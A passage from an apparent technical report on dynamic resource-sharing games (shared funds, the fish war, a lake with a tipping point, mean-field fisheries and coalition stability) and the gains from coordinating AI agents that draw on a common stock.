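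We can check that the joint plan is not an equilibrium when agents respond to the balance. Suppose each of two agents can follow a rule of spending either 1 per cent of the balance (the joint plan) or 2 per cent. If an agent's spending starts at c₀ and grows at rate g, its total payoff is (ln c₀)/d + g/d². With a starting balance of 1,000, the payoffs are as follows, with agent A's first.

| | B spends 1% | B spends 2% |
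|---|---|---|
| A spends 1% | 190, 190 | 165, 200 |
| A spends 2% | 200, 165 | 175, 175 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with spending 2 per cent in the place of heavy use.

In this section's equilibrium, each agent takes a constant share. Long (2010) reports in *Dynamic Games in the Economics of Natural Resources* that games of this type generally have a continuum of other feedback equilibria with more complicated rules.

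### What cooperation is worth

The formula for the total payoff also gives the gain from cooperation. Under the joint plan, spending starts at dx/n and grows at r − d, so each agent's payoff is

(1/d) [ ln(dx/n) + (r − d)/d ].

At the feedback equilibrium, spending starts at dx and grows at r − nd, and the payoff is

(1/d) [ ln(dx) + (r − nd)/d ].

The difference is

(n − 1 − ln n)/d per agent.

The n − 1 term comes from faster growth, and the −ln n term comes from lower initial consumption. The gain is zero for one agent and positive for two or more.

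For two agents, it is (1 − 0.693)/0.02, or about 15.3. A gain of 15.3 in units of discounted logarithms means little by itself, so it helps to convert it into spending. Multiplying an agent's spending by m at every moment adds (ln m)/d to its payoff. Setting this equal to the gain gives

m = e^(n−1)/n.

For two agents, m is about 1.36, so cooperation benefits each of them as much as a permanent 36 per cent increase in spending. For three agents, m is 2.5, and for four it is 5.0.

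Neither r nor d appears in this formula because two effects of patience cancel. Patient agents care more about the distant future, which by itself would give them more to gain, but they also use less of the resource at the equilibrium, so the two paths move apart more slowly.

The benefit of the joint plan takes decades to appear. Two self-interested agents start by taking 20 a year each, while the joint plan starts them at 10 but with faster growth. The annual amounts become equal after (ln n)/((n − 1)d) years, which is 35 years for two agents and 23 for four. A ten-year trial of the two arrangements would find that both agents took more every year without the agreement. Tests of agents sharing a stock therefore need to measure what remains at the end as well as what the agents took.

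The efficiency ratio, which worked for bidding and for crowding, is not meaningful here because it depends on the units of spending. For two agents, it would be 175/190, or 0.92. If we count spending in thousands of units, every logarithm falls by 6.9, the payoffs become −171 and −155, and the ratio rises to 1.10, which would wrongly imply that the equilibrium is better than the optimum. The multiplier m does not depend on the units. Its inverse is the fraction of spending under the joint plan that would leave agents as well off as they are at the equilibrium. This fraction is 0.74 for two agents, 0.41 for three and 0.20 for four, and it has no positive lower bound, unlike efficiency under the Kelly mechanism, which is guaranteed to be at least three-quarters.

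### Agents that commit to a plan

Suppose each agent must decide at the start how much of the resource it will use at each future date. An open-loop equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in such plans, which depend only on time and the starting stock. Engwerda and Reddy, in *A Positioning of Cooperative Differential Games*, interpret these plans as binding commitments that agents submit to an authority, which enforces them. The agents choose the plans themselves, and each still considers only its own payoff.

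We can find the equilibrium by measuring all spending by how much of the starting balance, x₀, it uses. Because the fund earns interest, spending one unit in t years takes only e^(−rt) units today. The plans are feasible if these amounts total no more than x₀. Agent i takes the others' plans as fixed, so they use a fixed part of x₀ and leave it the rest, y. It then faces the same problem as a lone agent with a fund of y, and its best plan is to start at dy and raise its spending at the rate r − d. If the agents divide the fund equally, y is x₀/n, so each starts at dx₀/n.

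This is exactly the joint plan. The two agents each start by taking 10 a year and the fund grows at 3 per cent, even though neither has agreed to restrain itself.

The result follows from what happens to a unit that one agent saves. At a feedback equilibrium, the other agents see a higher balance and spend part of it. If the agents have instead committed to schedules, the others do not respond, and the saver keeps the whole return of 5 per cent. The group earns the same return, so one agent has the same incentive to save as all of them together.

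Amir and Nannerup (2006), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, proved the same result for a game with discrete periods, and they credit earlier work on fisheries with showing it in continuous time. They argue that the result extends to other payoffs, other growth laws and unequal agents, provided that the agents affect each other only through the stock. The result fails for the oil-exporting countries of OPEC, which own their wells separately, because each country's output lowers the price the others get, and committing to a schedule does not change that. It also fails if agents benefit from the stock directly. If a well-filled energy reserve protects everyone against blackouts, an agent deciding how much to save considers only its own protection.

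Giving agents more information can therefore make the group worse off. Amir and Nannerup find that efficiency is highest when agents see nothing after the start and lowest when they see the current stock. Efficiency can rise again when agents also remember what each of them took, because they can then threaten to retaliate.

### When a plan cannot be carried out

An important weakness of the open-loop result is that, in a shared fund, a change in one agent's plan can make another's impossible. Suppose one of two agents spends 10 per cent more than its half of the joint plan allows, while the other keeps to its schedule. Their schedules add up to more than the fund can ever pay, so the fund runs out after about 152 years, and the second agent can no longer spend what it committed to.

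The usual definition of an open-loop equilibrium avoids this problem by ruling such changes out. In Long and colleagues' version, an agent may consider only alternatives that keep the whole set of plans feasible. With logarithmic payoffs, this restriction matters little, because an agent that emptied the fund would have nothing left to spend and so suffer an infinite loss. But an agent that miscalculates or has a different payoff could still empty the fund, and the others, committed to fixed schedules, could not respond.

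The restriction also doesn't determine how the agents divide the fund. If one agent's plan uses 90 per cent of the starting balance, the other's best feasible plan is to use the remaining 10 per cent. The first agent cannot then claim any more, so this is also an open-loop equilibrium. It wastes nothing, but it isn't the joint optimum, because an equal split gives a higher sum of logarithms.

This matters for Amir and Nannerup's suggestion that a regulator could have each user of a resource independently submit a plan for the whole period and then penalise anyone who departs from it. They expect this to be easier than setting quotas, because it avoids negotiation and because no single user would gain by departing from its plan while the others keep to theirs. The proposal would remove the incentive to take what others save. But if two agents each submit a plan for 60 per cent of the fund,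 the plans cannot both be carried out, and the regulator has to decide who gets less, which brings back the negotiation over shares that the proposal was meant to avoid.

Fixed schedules also work badly when something unexpected happens, as Amir and Nannerup acknowledge. If the fund loses a tenth of its value on the first day and nobody revises the joint plan, the fund is empty after 115 years. If the agents instead each spend 1 per cent of the current balance, the same loss lowers their spending by a tenth and the fund never runs out.

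The obvious remedy is to let the agents make new plans after a surprise, but if everyone knows that a shortfall leads to new plans for all, an agent can overspend first and leave the others to bear part of the shortfall. Amir and Nannerup therefore seem too optimistic when they say that their equilibrium survives replanning because the joint plan is still optimal when the agents recalculate it from any new balance. Long and colleagues hold that an open-loop equilibrium is generally safe only while nobody has departed from it.

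### How long a commitment has to last

Agents could also commit for a limited time and then plan again. Amir and Nannerup's discrete version of the fund shows how much this helps. With two agents that respond to the balance once per period, the stock is multiplied in each period by

Gb/(2 − b),

where G is the growth factor of the stock over the period and b is the discount factor, the weight that an agent keeps on payoffs one period later. Under the joint plan, the multiple is Gb. (The paper prints the two formulas the wrong way round.) The first formula also applies if agents spend continuously within each period according to a fixed schedule. For a period of T years, G is e^(0.05T) and b is e^(−0.02T), which gives the following average growth rates.

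| Length of commitment | Average growth of the fund, two agents |
|---|---|
| None (feedback equilibrium) | 1.0% |
| 1 year | 1.0% |
| 10 years | 1.3% |
| 50 years | 2.0% |
| 100 years | 2.4% |
| For ever (joint plan) | 3.0% |

Short commitments achieve very little. Even a 50-year commitment, which is as long as 1/d, closes only half of the gap. Within a commitment period, no agent responds to what another saves, but whatever is left at the end goes into a new round where they all do. So a coordinator that relies on commitment alone needs agents to make commitments that are long compared with their planning horizon. This is probably unrealistic for software that developers replace every few months, unless the commitment binds the organisations that run the agents.

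Long and colleagues mention that preventing the agents from observing the stock can also make open-loop behaviour credible. A coordinator could do this by hiding the balance. The agents could not then respond to each other's savings, but they would not notice a shortfall either, so someone else would have to watch the balance.

### The fish war

The best-known model of this kind is older and uses seasons instead of continuous time. Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, wrote at a time of frequent international conflicts over fishing rights. In their model, two countries fish the same waters, and each decides how much to catch from the current stock and not from how the other has behaved before. This is a feedback equilibrium in discrete time. If x is the stock at the start of a season and the countries together catch C, the next season's stock is

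(x − C)^a,

where a lies between 0 and 1. The units are such that a stock nobody fishes settles at 1. Payoffs are again logarithmic, and b is the discount factor from one season to the next.

Zaccour (2023), in *Governance, strategic interactions and game theory*, gives the solution for any number of agents. Under the joint plan, each takes a share (1 − ab)/n of the stock. At the feedback equilibrium, each takes

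(1 − ab)/(n − ab(n − 1)).

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.95, ab is 0.475, so the joint plan leaves 47.5 per cent of the fish in the water every season, whatever the number of agents. The stock stops changing when x = (0.475x)^0.5, so it settles at x = 0.475. Two rivals take 34 per cent each and leave 31 per cent, so the stock settles at 0.31. Four rivals take 20 per cent each, and the stock settles at 0.18.

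| | Long-run stock | Long-run catch per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Joint plan, two agents | 0.475 | 0.125 |
| Two rivals | 0.31 | 0.107 |
| Joint plan, four agents | 0.475 | 0.062 |
| Four rivals | 0.18 | 0.038 |

Self-interested agents take a larger share of the stock but end up catching fewer fish. If two agents abandon the joint plan when the stock is at 0.475, each catches 0.164 in the first season instead of 0.125, then 0.132 in the second. In the third, each catches 0.119, which is less than the plan would have given them that season.

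Even so, rivalry does much less harm here than in the fund. By the same conversion, cooperation from the start is worth a permanent increase in consumption of about 12 per cent for two agents and 51 per cent for four, compared with 36 per cent and 400 per cent in the fund. Payoffs are logarithmic in both models, so the difference comes from the growth law and the discounting. A small fish stock regrows faster in proportion to its size than a large one. If a quarter of the full stock remains after fishing, it doubles by the next season, and if a hundredth remains, it grows tenfold. The stock therefore partly recovers from overfishing and settles at a lower level instead of shrinking for ever. The fund earns 5 per cent whatever its size, so lost growth is never made up.

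Many real stocks lie between the two models. The energy reserve in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also regrows proportionally faster as it empties, but never above a fixed rate, so sustained heavy use can still exhaust it. To estimate the gain from cooperation, a coordinator should therefore first measure how the resource recovers from a low level. The formula e^(n−1)/n is likely to exaggerate the gain for a stock that recovers well.

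### What depends on the logarithm

Logarithmic payoffs make the mathematics easy, but there is no particular reason why a software agent should have them. Long and colleagues solve the same game for payoffs of the form c^β, where β is between 0 and 1. In the notation used here, each agent at the feedback equilibrium takes the share

(d − βr)/(1 − nβ)

of the stock, as long as nβ is less than 1 and βr is less than d. As β approaches 0, the share approaches d, the logarithmic result. The same formula with β = −1 gives the solution for a payoff of −1/c. An agent with this payoff dislikes low spending more strongly than one with a logarithmic payoff, while an agent with a payoff of c^(1/4) minds it less and is more willing to shift spending from one time to another.

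The table compares the three payoffs with r = 5 per cent and d = 2 per cent. The last two columns show the factor by which an agent's equilibrium spending would have to rise permanently to match the joint plan.

| Payoff | Growth, joint plan | Growth, two rivals | Growth, three rivals | Factor, two agents | Factor, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c^(1/4) | 4% | 2% | −4% | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| ln c | 3% | 1% | −1% | 1.4 | 2.5 |
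| −1/c | 1.5% | 0.3% | −0.25% | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The gain depends heavily on the payoff. For three agents, it ranges from a third more spending to nine times as much. The figures of 1.36 and 5.0 are correct for logarithmic agents in a fund with steady growth, but a coordinator should not expect them in other settings.

With logarithmic payoffs, an agent also ignores the interest rate and takes the same share whatever the others take. Neither holds for other payoffs. With a payoff of c^(1/4), an agent takes more when it expects the others to take more, so each new agent leads all the existing ones to take more. Two agents take 1.5 per cent each, and three take 3 per cent each. With four, there is no equilibrium in which each takes a constant share. With a payoff of −1/c, agents take less when others take more, which reduces the damage.

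The number of agents that the fund can support, by contrast, does not depend on the payoff's curvature. In all three rows, the fund grows with two self-interested agents and shrinks with three. To see why, suppose the balance stays constant. The n agents then spend all the interest, so each spends r/n of the balance. An agent that saves one unit earns r on it but loses (n − 1)r/n to the others, which leaves a return of r/n. Constant spending is the best choice only if this return equals the discount rate d. The dividing line between growth and decline is therefore r = nd, which is 2.5 agents with these rates.

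Logarithmic payoffs also aren't needed to show that agents overuse a stock when they respond to its level, or that committed agents with equal shares follow the joint plan. But the second result relies on ruling out plans that empty the fund, and without logarithmic payoffs this can exclude plans that an agent would prefer. Suppose ten agents have a payoff of c^(1/4) and have all committed to the joint plan, in which each spends 0.1 per cent of the balance. If one agent spends three times its planned amount and the others keep to their schedules, the fund is empty after about 179 years and nobody gets anything after that. The overspending agent still gains as much as it would from spending 45 per cent more for ever, because it discounts the later loss. With n agents and payoffs of the form c^β, draining the fund benefits an agent whenever nβ is greater than 1, so for any β above 0 the temptation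 exists in a large enough group. An authority that enforces plans would have to stop such an agent well before the balance reached zero.

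## Deciding whether coordination is worth its cost

Coordination is worthwhile if the gain from the joint plan exceeds what agents use up in agreeing on it and running it. In the shared fund with logarithmic payoffs, the gain is equivalent to multiplying every agent's spending by e^(n−1)/n, where n is the number of agents. For two agents this factor is 1.36, so they benefit as long as meters, messages and administration use up less than 26 per cent of their spending (1 − 1/1.36). For four agents, the limit is 80 per cent. In the fish war, where the stock recovers better, the limits are only about 11 per cent for two agents and 34 per cent for four.

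Delay and reliance on one controller reduce the gain itself. If the agents take T years to agree and act selfishly in the meantime, the gain in the fund shrinks by the factor e^(−dT), where d is the discount rate. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, five years of negotiation reduces the gain by about a tenth.

Now suppose that one controller runs the joint plan and has a constant chance h per year of failing for good, after which the agents go back to the feedback equilibrium. The gain per agent is then

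(n − 1 − ln n)/(d + h)

instead of (n − 1 − ln n)/d. A controller that fails once in 50 years on average halves the gain, and the multiplier for two agents drops from 1.36 to 1.17. If it fails once in ten years, the multiplier is only 1.05, and modest running costs would wipe out the benefit. This is still optimistic, because it assumes that the failure does not damage the fund.

These costs are fairly easy to estimate. The gain is harder, because it depends on how the stock behaves and on what the agents would do without coordination.

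### A lake with a tipping point

In the lake game, several agents release phosphorus into a lake, mostly as runoff from farmland. Each benefits from its own releases and suffers from the total. The shared resource is the lake's capacity to absorb phosphorus.

Cai and colleagues solve a version in which the density of phosphorus in the water, P, changes at the rate

Ṗ = L − 0.85P + 0.019M · P²/(P² + 2.4²).

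L is the total release and M is the phosphorus in the mud at the bottom. The second term is the phosphorus that flows out or settles, and the third is the phosphorus that returns from the mud, which rises steeply once the water is moderately polluted. The parameters come from Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, except that the exponent is 2 instead of the estimated 8 to simplify the calculations. An agent that releases Lₐ gets a payoff of ln Lₐ − cP² at each moment, where c is the weight of the damage.

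With M = 179, a clean lake can absorb a release of at most about 0.347. If the agents release slightly more, P climbs from about 1 to about 2.5 before the lake again absorbs as much as it receives. The agents then have to cut the release below about 0.305 before the lake recovers. With M = 240, once P passes about 1.5, it keeps rising to almost 4 even if all releases stop.

To find the open-loop equilibrium, Cai and colleagues first compute every steady state, a level at which P stops changing. They then trace a path from the starting lake to each steady state that it can reach and keep the path with the highest welfare. The feedback equilibrium takes more work:

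1. Guess a release rule and the value of the lake to an agent at 601 levels of P between 0 and 6.
2. At each level, find the release that satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation for the current guess of the value.
3. Simulate the lake under the new rule from each level and compute the welfare that results.
4. Average this welfare with the old value, and repeat until neither the rule nor the value changes.

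The equation in step 2 can have two solutions, and the rule can jump where the method switches between them. Running the same procedure with one agent gives the joint optimum, because with logarithmic payoffs the best total release does not depend on the number of agents.

The table gives the results for M = 179. Welfare is each agent's total discounted payoff. Where the open-loop equilibrium has two entries, the initial state of the lake determines which one applies.

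| | Joint optimum | Open-loop equilibrium | Feedback equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents: long-run P | 0.85 | 0.95 or 3.81 | 0.88 |
| Two agents: welfare at that level | −44 | −45 or −81 | −45 |
| Two agents: welfare starting from P = 6 | −67 | −86 | −71 |
| Three agents: long-run P | 0.85 | 0.99 or 4.56 | 0.92 |
| Three agents: welfare at that level | −54 | −55 or −106 | −54 |
| Three agents: welfare starting from P = 6 | −77 | −110 | −86 |

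At the feedback equilibrium, the lake ends up almost as clean as at the joint optimum. This also holds when the mud changes over time, with a long-run P of 0.81 for two agents compared with 0.78 at the joint optimum. With three agents and changing mud, the open-loop equilibrium has only a polluted steady state.

The open-loop equilibrium matched the joint plan in the fund but does worse than the joint plan in the lake, because phosphorus directly harms every user.

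Cai and colleagues conclude that agents who follow the feedback rule could come close to the best possible welfare without regulation. This holds for a clean lake but much less so for a polluted one. The welfare figures imply a discount rate of slightly over 4 per cent, so one point of welfare is worth about as much as a permanent 4 per cent increase in an agent's own release, with pollution unchanged. By this measure, starting from P = 6, the joint plan is worth about 19 per cent more than the feedback equilibrium for two agents and 47 per cent more for three. Cai and colleagues mention this exception, but it matters a great deal to anyone who takes over a resource in poor condition.

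When M = 240 and P starts at 6, coordination again gains little over the feedback equilibrium, because even the joint plan leaves the lake polluted. Welfare for two agents is −133 under the joint plan and −134 at the feedback equilibrium. Coordination therefore adds most when a lake is badly polluted but can still recover.

### Why one game can have several feedback equilibria

The procedure finds one feedback equilibrium, which may not be the only one or the best. A feedback rule specifies a release for every level of P, including levels the lake never reaches, and what agents expect others to release at those levels affects what they do now. If agent A expects B to release more when P rises, A has a reason to hold back, because its own pollution would lead B to pollute more. If A expects B to cut back instead, A can pollute and leave B to compensate.

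To see this in the equations, write f(P) for the change in P when nobody releases anything, G(P) for the rule that each of the others follows, and ρ for the discount rate. At a steady state, an agent's best release satisfies

1/Lₐ = 2cP / (ρ − f′(P) − (n − 1)G′(P)).

The left side of the equation is the benefit of releasing one more unit, and the right side is the lasting harm to the agent that releases it. A larger slope G′ increases this harm, which gives the agent more reason to limit its releases. The equation does not determine G′, so different slopes can support different steady states.

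The need for stability limits how much this can achieve. If releases rise too quickly with P, a small increase in pollution leads to further increases and the lake moves away from the steady state, so nG′ must be less than −f′. When the two are equal, the equation gives the steady state that a single planner with a discount rate of nρ would choose. With two agents and M = 179, this is a P of about 0.92. Cai and colleagues compute a slightly better value, 0.88, which may be due to numerical error near the jump in their rule.

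As agents become more patient, ρ and nρ approach zero, and the best feedback equilibrium approaches the joint optimum. Patient agents in the lake therefore have little to gain from a coordinator, whereas in the fund patience did not affect the gain from cooperation. Impatient agents in the lake have more to gain, and language-model agents sometimes act impatiently.

Early work mostly considered linear rules, in which releases change by the same amount for every unit of P. In 1993, Dockner and Long claimed that non-linear rules reduce the over-use of a shared resource. But Wirl showed in 2007 that this requires the elasticity of marginal utility to increase with the release. This elasticity is the percentage by which the benefit of a further unit falls when an agent raises its release by 1 per cent. With a benefit of 10L − L²/2, it rises from 0.11 per cent at L = 1 to 1 per cent at L = 5.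 With a logarithmic benefit, it is always 1 per cent.

Wirl proved that when payoffs depend on the release raised to a power a, and a is less than 1/n, only one continuous equilibrium rule exists. The slope calculation above cannot show that other continuous rules exist, because it checks a rule only near the steady state, and an equilibrium rule has to work at every level. But Cai and colleagues dropped the requirement of continuity, solved Wirl's model with two agents and a = 0.2, and found a rule that jumps, much like the one for the lake. Software can follow such a rule easily, so Wirl's result is probably a less serious objection for AI agents, provided they all expect the jump at the same level.

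*Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* proves that there are infinitely many feedback equilibria when a renewable resource is productive enough. All of them over-use the resource, but some keep the stock arbitrarily close to its efficient level for an arbitrarily long time. Taking as much as possible can also be an equilibrium if there are many agents, or if they are impatient or can extract quickly.

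The gain from coordination depends on which equilibrium the agents would otherwise reach. If a good equilibrium exists, a coordinator may only have to announce it. This takes much less effort than running a joint plan, because no agent gains by deviating from an equilibrium on its own.

### Inefficiency without over-use

A healthy stock does not prove that coordination is unnecessary. Dutta and Sundaram found in *The tragedy of the commons?* that feedback equilibria in games like the fish war can leave more of the resource unused than the joint optimum would, but that the payoffs are always suboptimal.

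To see how under-use can happen, suppose two agents harvest a stock each season, and each agent's payoff is its catch. If y remains after the harvest, the next season's stock is 2y − y²/100. The discount factor is 0.95. Both agents follow the same rule. If the stock is at least 90, they harvest it down to 68.4 and split the catch equally. If it is below 90, each tries to take everything.

Starting from 90, the stock returns to 90 every season and each agent catches 10.8, for a total discounted payoff of 216. An agent that takes more pushes the next season's stock below 90 and sets off a scramble. It can get at most 79, by immediately taking everything the other agent leaves. Holding back during a scramble is pointless, since the other agent takes whatever remains. So the rule is an equilibrium, even though it depends only on the current stock and the agents do not remember who took what.

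The joint optimum would leave only 47.4 after each harvest, and each agent would then catch 12.5 a season. Starting from 90, each would get a total of 258. The agents under-use the resource because both expect a race to harvest it if it falls below 90.

If the agents instead expected the scramble to begin at a stock of about 72, they would get the highest possible payoff from any stock at or above that level. They would still destroy any smaller stock, so the rule is not optimal for every starting point. A coordinator could greatly improve the outcome just by changing the level at which agents expect a scramble, or by making sure the stock starts above it.

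Some evidence from people suggests that the resource's starting level matters. In *An Experimental Study of a Common Property Renewable Resource Game*, pairs of people extracted a renewable resource in continuous time and reached several different steady states. Simple rules of thumb led to resource levels similar to those of the best equilibrium. The effect of aggressive strategies on the resource depended on its initial level, and the study suggests ensuring that this level is healthy.

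Random variation in regrowth can raise or lower the gain from coordination. *Strategic Exploitation of a Common-Property Resource under Uncertainty* (2012) identifies cases in which more risk worsens the commons problem and others in which it reduces it. A coordinator therefore cannot assume that an unpredictable resource needs more coordination.

### Very large groups

When thousands of agents share a stock, each has almost no effect on it, so a self-interested agent has almost no reason to conserve it. Mean-field games describe the limit of infinitely many agents, in which each responds to the group's average behaviour and treats that average as fixed. This makes the game easier to solve, because we only need to find a typical agent's best response to the average and check that the same average results when every agent behaves that way.

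Dayanıklı and Laurière (2025), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games*, modelled a fishery whose stock starts at 70 per cent of its unfished level. They treated anything below 30 per cent as a cause for concern. The stock falls below 30 per cent if all agents ignore their own effect on it, but stays near 50 per cent if they all choose as though the whole group would do the same.

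Dayanıklı and Laurière then compared two kinds of partial cooperation. In one, every agent gives weight λ to the group's actual average effort and 1 − λ to what the average would be if everyone copied that agent. In the other, a fraction p of the agents are entirely self-interested, and the rest cooperate fully with each other. Both λ and p measure the degree of self-interest, so we can compare the two kinds of cooperation when λ = p.

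| λ or p | Every agent partly cooperative | Some fully cooperative, the rest self-interested |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Stays above 30% | Stays above 30% |
| 0.5 | Stays above 30% | Falls below 30% |
| 0.7 | Stays above 30% | Falls below 30% |
| 1 | Falls below 30% | Falls below 30% |

Modest cooperation by all agents protects the fish stock better than full cooperation by half of them. In the mixed group, self-interested agents fish more when the others hold back, and the cooperative agents then have to cut back further.

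This is encouraging for a developer who controls all the agents, because slightly changing each agent's objective requires no messages or central controller. In the quality-setting game of Conitzer and Oesterheld, by contrast, almost fully aligned interests could still lead to the worst outcome. A developer who controls only half of the agents should expect the other half to take advantage of the restraint shown by the developer's agents.

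However, the fishery model makes cooperation look better by ignoring the loss to buyers. The price of fish falls as the total catch rises, so cooperative agents also hold back to keep the price up, as a cartel would. The results are also less general than they seem, because the simulation covers only a short period and fish left at the end have no value to the agents. A longer simulation might require a different degree of cooperation to keep the stock above 30 per cent.

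### Coordinating only some of the time

Agents may need to coordinate only at certain moments. In *When Should Agents Coordinate in Differentiable Sequential Decision Problems?*, Probine, Low and colleagues (2026) studied this for robots that share a single objective. The robots' interests don't conflict, so the team loses only when each robot's action is the best reply to the others' actions but the combination is poor.

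In their simplest example, two robots choose positions x and y on a line and want to be apart without moving far. Their shared cost is

0.5(x² + y²) + exp(−((x − y)/1.5)²).

If both agents stay at 0, the cost is 1. Neither can lower it by moving alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. If they move about 0.57 in opposite directions, the cost falls to 0.886.

At 0, the second derivative of the cost with respect to each robot's own position is 0.11, so the cost rises when one robot moves alone. The cross derivative is 0.89. When the robots move equal distances in opposite directions, the curvature per robot is 0.11 − 0.89 = −0.78, so the cost falls. At a coordinated solution, the cost must curve upwards in every direction in which the agents could move together, while at an uncoordinated solution it only has to do so in the directions that each agent controls.

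Coordination lowers the cost by 0.114 if the robots would otherwise always stay at 0. But there are three equilibria, one at 0 and two where the robots move apart. If the robots were equally likely to reach each of them, the average cost without coordination would be 0.924, and coordination would lower it by only 0.038. A communication link that costs 0.05 would therefore be worth adding in the first case but not the second.

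For decisions over several time steps, Probine and colleagues apply the test to each possible interval S. Coordinating during S rules out the solutions that the agents could improve by jointly changing their actions in those steps. Let f̄(S) be the average cost of the solutions that remain. The team chooses the probability p_S of coordinating during each interval to minimise

Σ [ c_S(p_S − q_S)² + p_S f̄(S) ],

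where q_S is the probability that the team would coordinate during S anyway and c_S, the weight on changing it, equals the length of the interval.

Probine and colleagues tried this on two robots moving along a line. With six steps, the robots sometimes swapped places for no benefit, and coordinating in steps 4 and 5 was enough to prevent this. With ten steps, more could go wrong, and the method put a high probability on coordinating from step 3 to step 8. They do not report a percentage saving for either case.

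Several short periods of coordination may not replace a long one. Probine and colleagues give an example with three time steps in which a solution passes the test for every pair of steps but fails it for all three together. The agents could therefore check every pair, find nothing to improve and still miss a better plan.

The method's recommendations also depend on an assumed penalty for any departure from the team's usual pattern, even a reduction in communication. A coordinator with real prices for messages would need to use those instead. The search for solutions starts from random points and can miss some solutions.

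The approach seems best suited to agents with one owner, like the eleven coding agents. If the agents have conflicting interests, coordinating for a few steps may not be enough, because an agent may gain by abandoning the agreed plan once the link closes.

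## Keeping every agent in the agreement

Even when a joint plan benefits every agent, one agent may do better by leaving while the others continue. In the shared fund with logarithmic payoffs, this incentive breaks up every coalition of more than two agents. But if one exit ends all cooperation, a group of any size stays together. How long an agreement lasts therefore depends largely on what the agents expect to happen after someone leaves or overuses the resource.

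### Dividing the gain

An agreement is individually rational if each agent gets at least as much as it would without one. With more than two agents this isn't enough, because several of them may do better by leaving together.

Suppose agents A, B and C save computing credits when they schedule their jobs jointly. An agent on its own saves nothing. A and B together save 60 credits a day, A and C save 40, B and C save 20, and all three save 120. Write v(S) for what a group S can save by itself and yᵢ for agent i's share of the 120. The division is in the core if, for every group S,

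Σ yᵢ ≥ v(S), summed over the agents in S.

No group can then do better by splitting off.

The Shapley value is a common way to set the shares. If the agents join one at a time, each agent's share is the amount its arrival adds to the total saving, averaged over all possible orders. C adds 0 if it comes first, 40 if it follows A alone, 20 if it follows B alone, and 60 if it comes last. There are six orders, and C comes first in two and last in two, so its share is (0 + 0 + 40 + 20 + 60 + 60)/6 = 30. A gets 50 and B gets 40. This division is in the core, since even A and B, the pair that could save the most on their own, would save only 60 that way and get 90 under this division.

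If coordinating all three agents costs 54 credits a day and the pairs save as much as before, the total saving falls to 66 and the Shapley values to 32, 22 and 12. A and B then get 54 together, so they would do better to leave and save 60. Shares of 40, 22 and 4 would keep everyone in. If the total saving fell below 60, no division could keep everyone in. Each agent belongs to two of the three pairs, so the pairs' shares add up to twice the total saving, which would then be less than the 120 that the pairs' separate savings add up to.

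The Shapley value is guaranteed to lie in the core only if the game is convex. In a convex game, an agent adds at least as much to a large group as to any smaller group within it. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) does not claim that its model is convex. Its AI agents can have overlapping skills, and a second good programmer usually adds less than the first. A coordinator that pays agents their Shapley values should therefore check separately that the payments lie in the core. This is easy with three agents but harder with 20, which can form more than a million groups.

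### Why only pairs hold together

In the credits example, a group that leaves the agreement no longer affects the others, but with a shared fund it still does, because everyone draws on the same balance.

A coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Suppose m of the n agents that share the fund form a coalition and the rest act alone. As shown earlier, a lone agent spends a share d of the balance x, whatever the others take. The coalition behaves like one agent, so it also spends dx in total, or dx/m per member. The fund then has n − m + 1 separate users and grows at the rate r − (n − m + 1)d.

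If one member leaves and the other m − 1 carry on, two things change for it:

1. Its spending rises from dx/m to dx, which adds (ln m)/d to its payoff.
2. The fund has one more separate user, so growth falls by d. Since a growth rate g contributes g/d² to the payoff, this costs 1/d.

Staying is therefore worth

(1 − ln m)/d,

which is positive only if m is less than e, about 2.72. The table uses a discount rate of 2 per cent.

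| Members before the exit | Value of staying | Effect of leaving, as a permanent change in spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.3 | −26% |
| 3 | −4.9 | +10% |
| 4 | −19.3 | +47% |
| 10 | −65.1 | +268% |

A pair is stable because neither member wants to leave and an outsider that joined would make it an unstable group of three. No group larger than a pair is stable. The total number of agents does not appear in the formula, so adding agents to the fund does not change this.

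If only one pair of the four agents cooperates, the fund shrinks by 1 per cent a year, compared with a 3 per cent decline without any agreement and 3 per cent growth under the joint plan. With two separate pairs, it grows by 1 per cent. Both pairs would gain by merging, but each of the four members would then gain by leaving.

The fish war is less favourable to agreements. With the values used earlier (a = 0.5 and b = 0.95), two agents keep to an agreement if nobody else fishes. If there is a third agent, the two are better off without their pact, because the outsider takes more when they hold back. Dropping the pact is worth as much to them as a permanent 14 per cent increase in catch. *The Rise and Fall of the Great Fish Pact under Endogenous Risk* (Walker, Weikard and Richter, 2015) discusses the "puzzle of small coalitions", in which theory predicts smaller groups than the fishing agreements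 that exist.

### What the others do after an exit

The calculation for the fund assumed that the remaining members carry on as if nothing had happened. Suppose instead that one exit ends all cooperation. An agent in the full coalition then compares the joint plan with the feedback equilibrium, and staying is worth

(n − 1 − ln n)/d,

the same as the whole gain from cooperation, so the full coalition holds whatever its size. With three agents, staying is now worth 45.1 instead of −4.9, although neither the fund nor the agents' patience has changed.

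Whether a group gains by leaving also depends on what the remaining agents are assumed to do. If k agents leave together and the rest stay together, staying is worth (1 − ln(n/k))/d to each of the k. They therefore gain by leaving if they make up less than about 37 per cent of the agents, which means up to three agents out of ten. If the rest split up, staying is worth (n − k − ln(n/k))/d, which is always positive, so no group gains by leaving the equal division.

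*Endogenous Coalition Formation in Contests* (Sánchez-Pagés, 2007) found this pattern in contests where groups spend resources to win a prize. If the rest of a group stays together when a member leaves, the only stable outcome is that everyone competes alone, but if the group breaks up, larger groups can be stable, including one that includes everyone. According to *Stable Coalitions*, the size of the stable group also depends on the membership rules and on whether agents move at the same time or in turn.

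The definition of the core depends on how agents outside a coalition S are assumed to behave, and Rettieva's *Cooperation in Bioresource Management Problems* reviews the options. In the classical definition of v(S), everyone outside S bands together against it. In the fund, the outsiders could do this by emptying it, which would give an agent with logarithmic payoffs a payoff of minus infinity, so nobody would ever leave the agreement. In two milder versions, the outsiders either keep their original equilibrium strategies or work out new ones after learning that S has formed. These two versions give the same result in the fund, because an outsider takes the same share either way.

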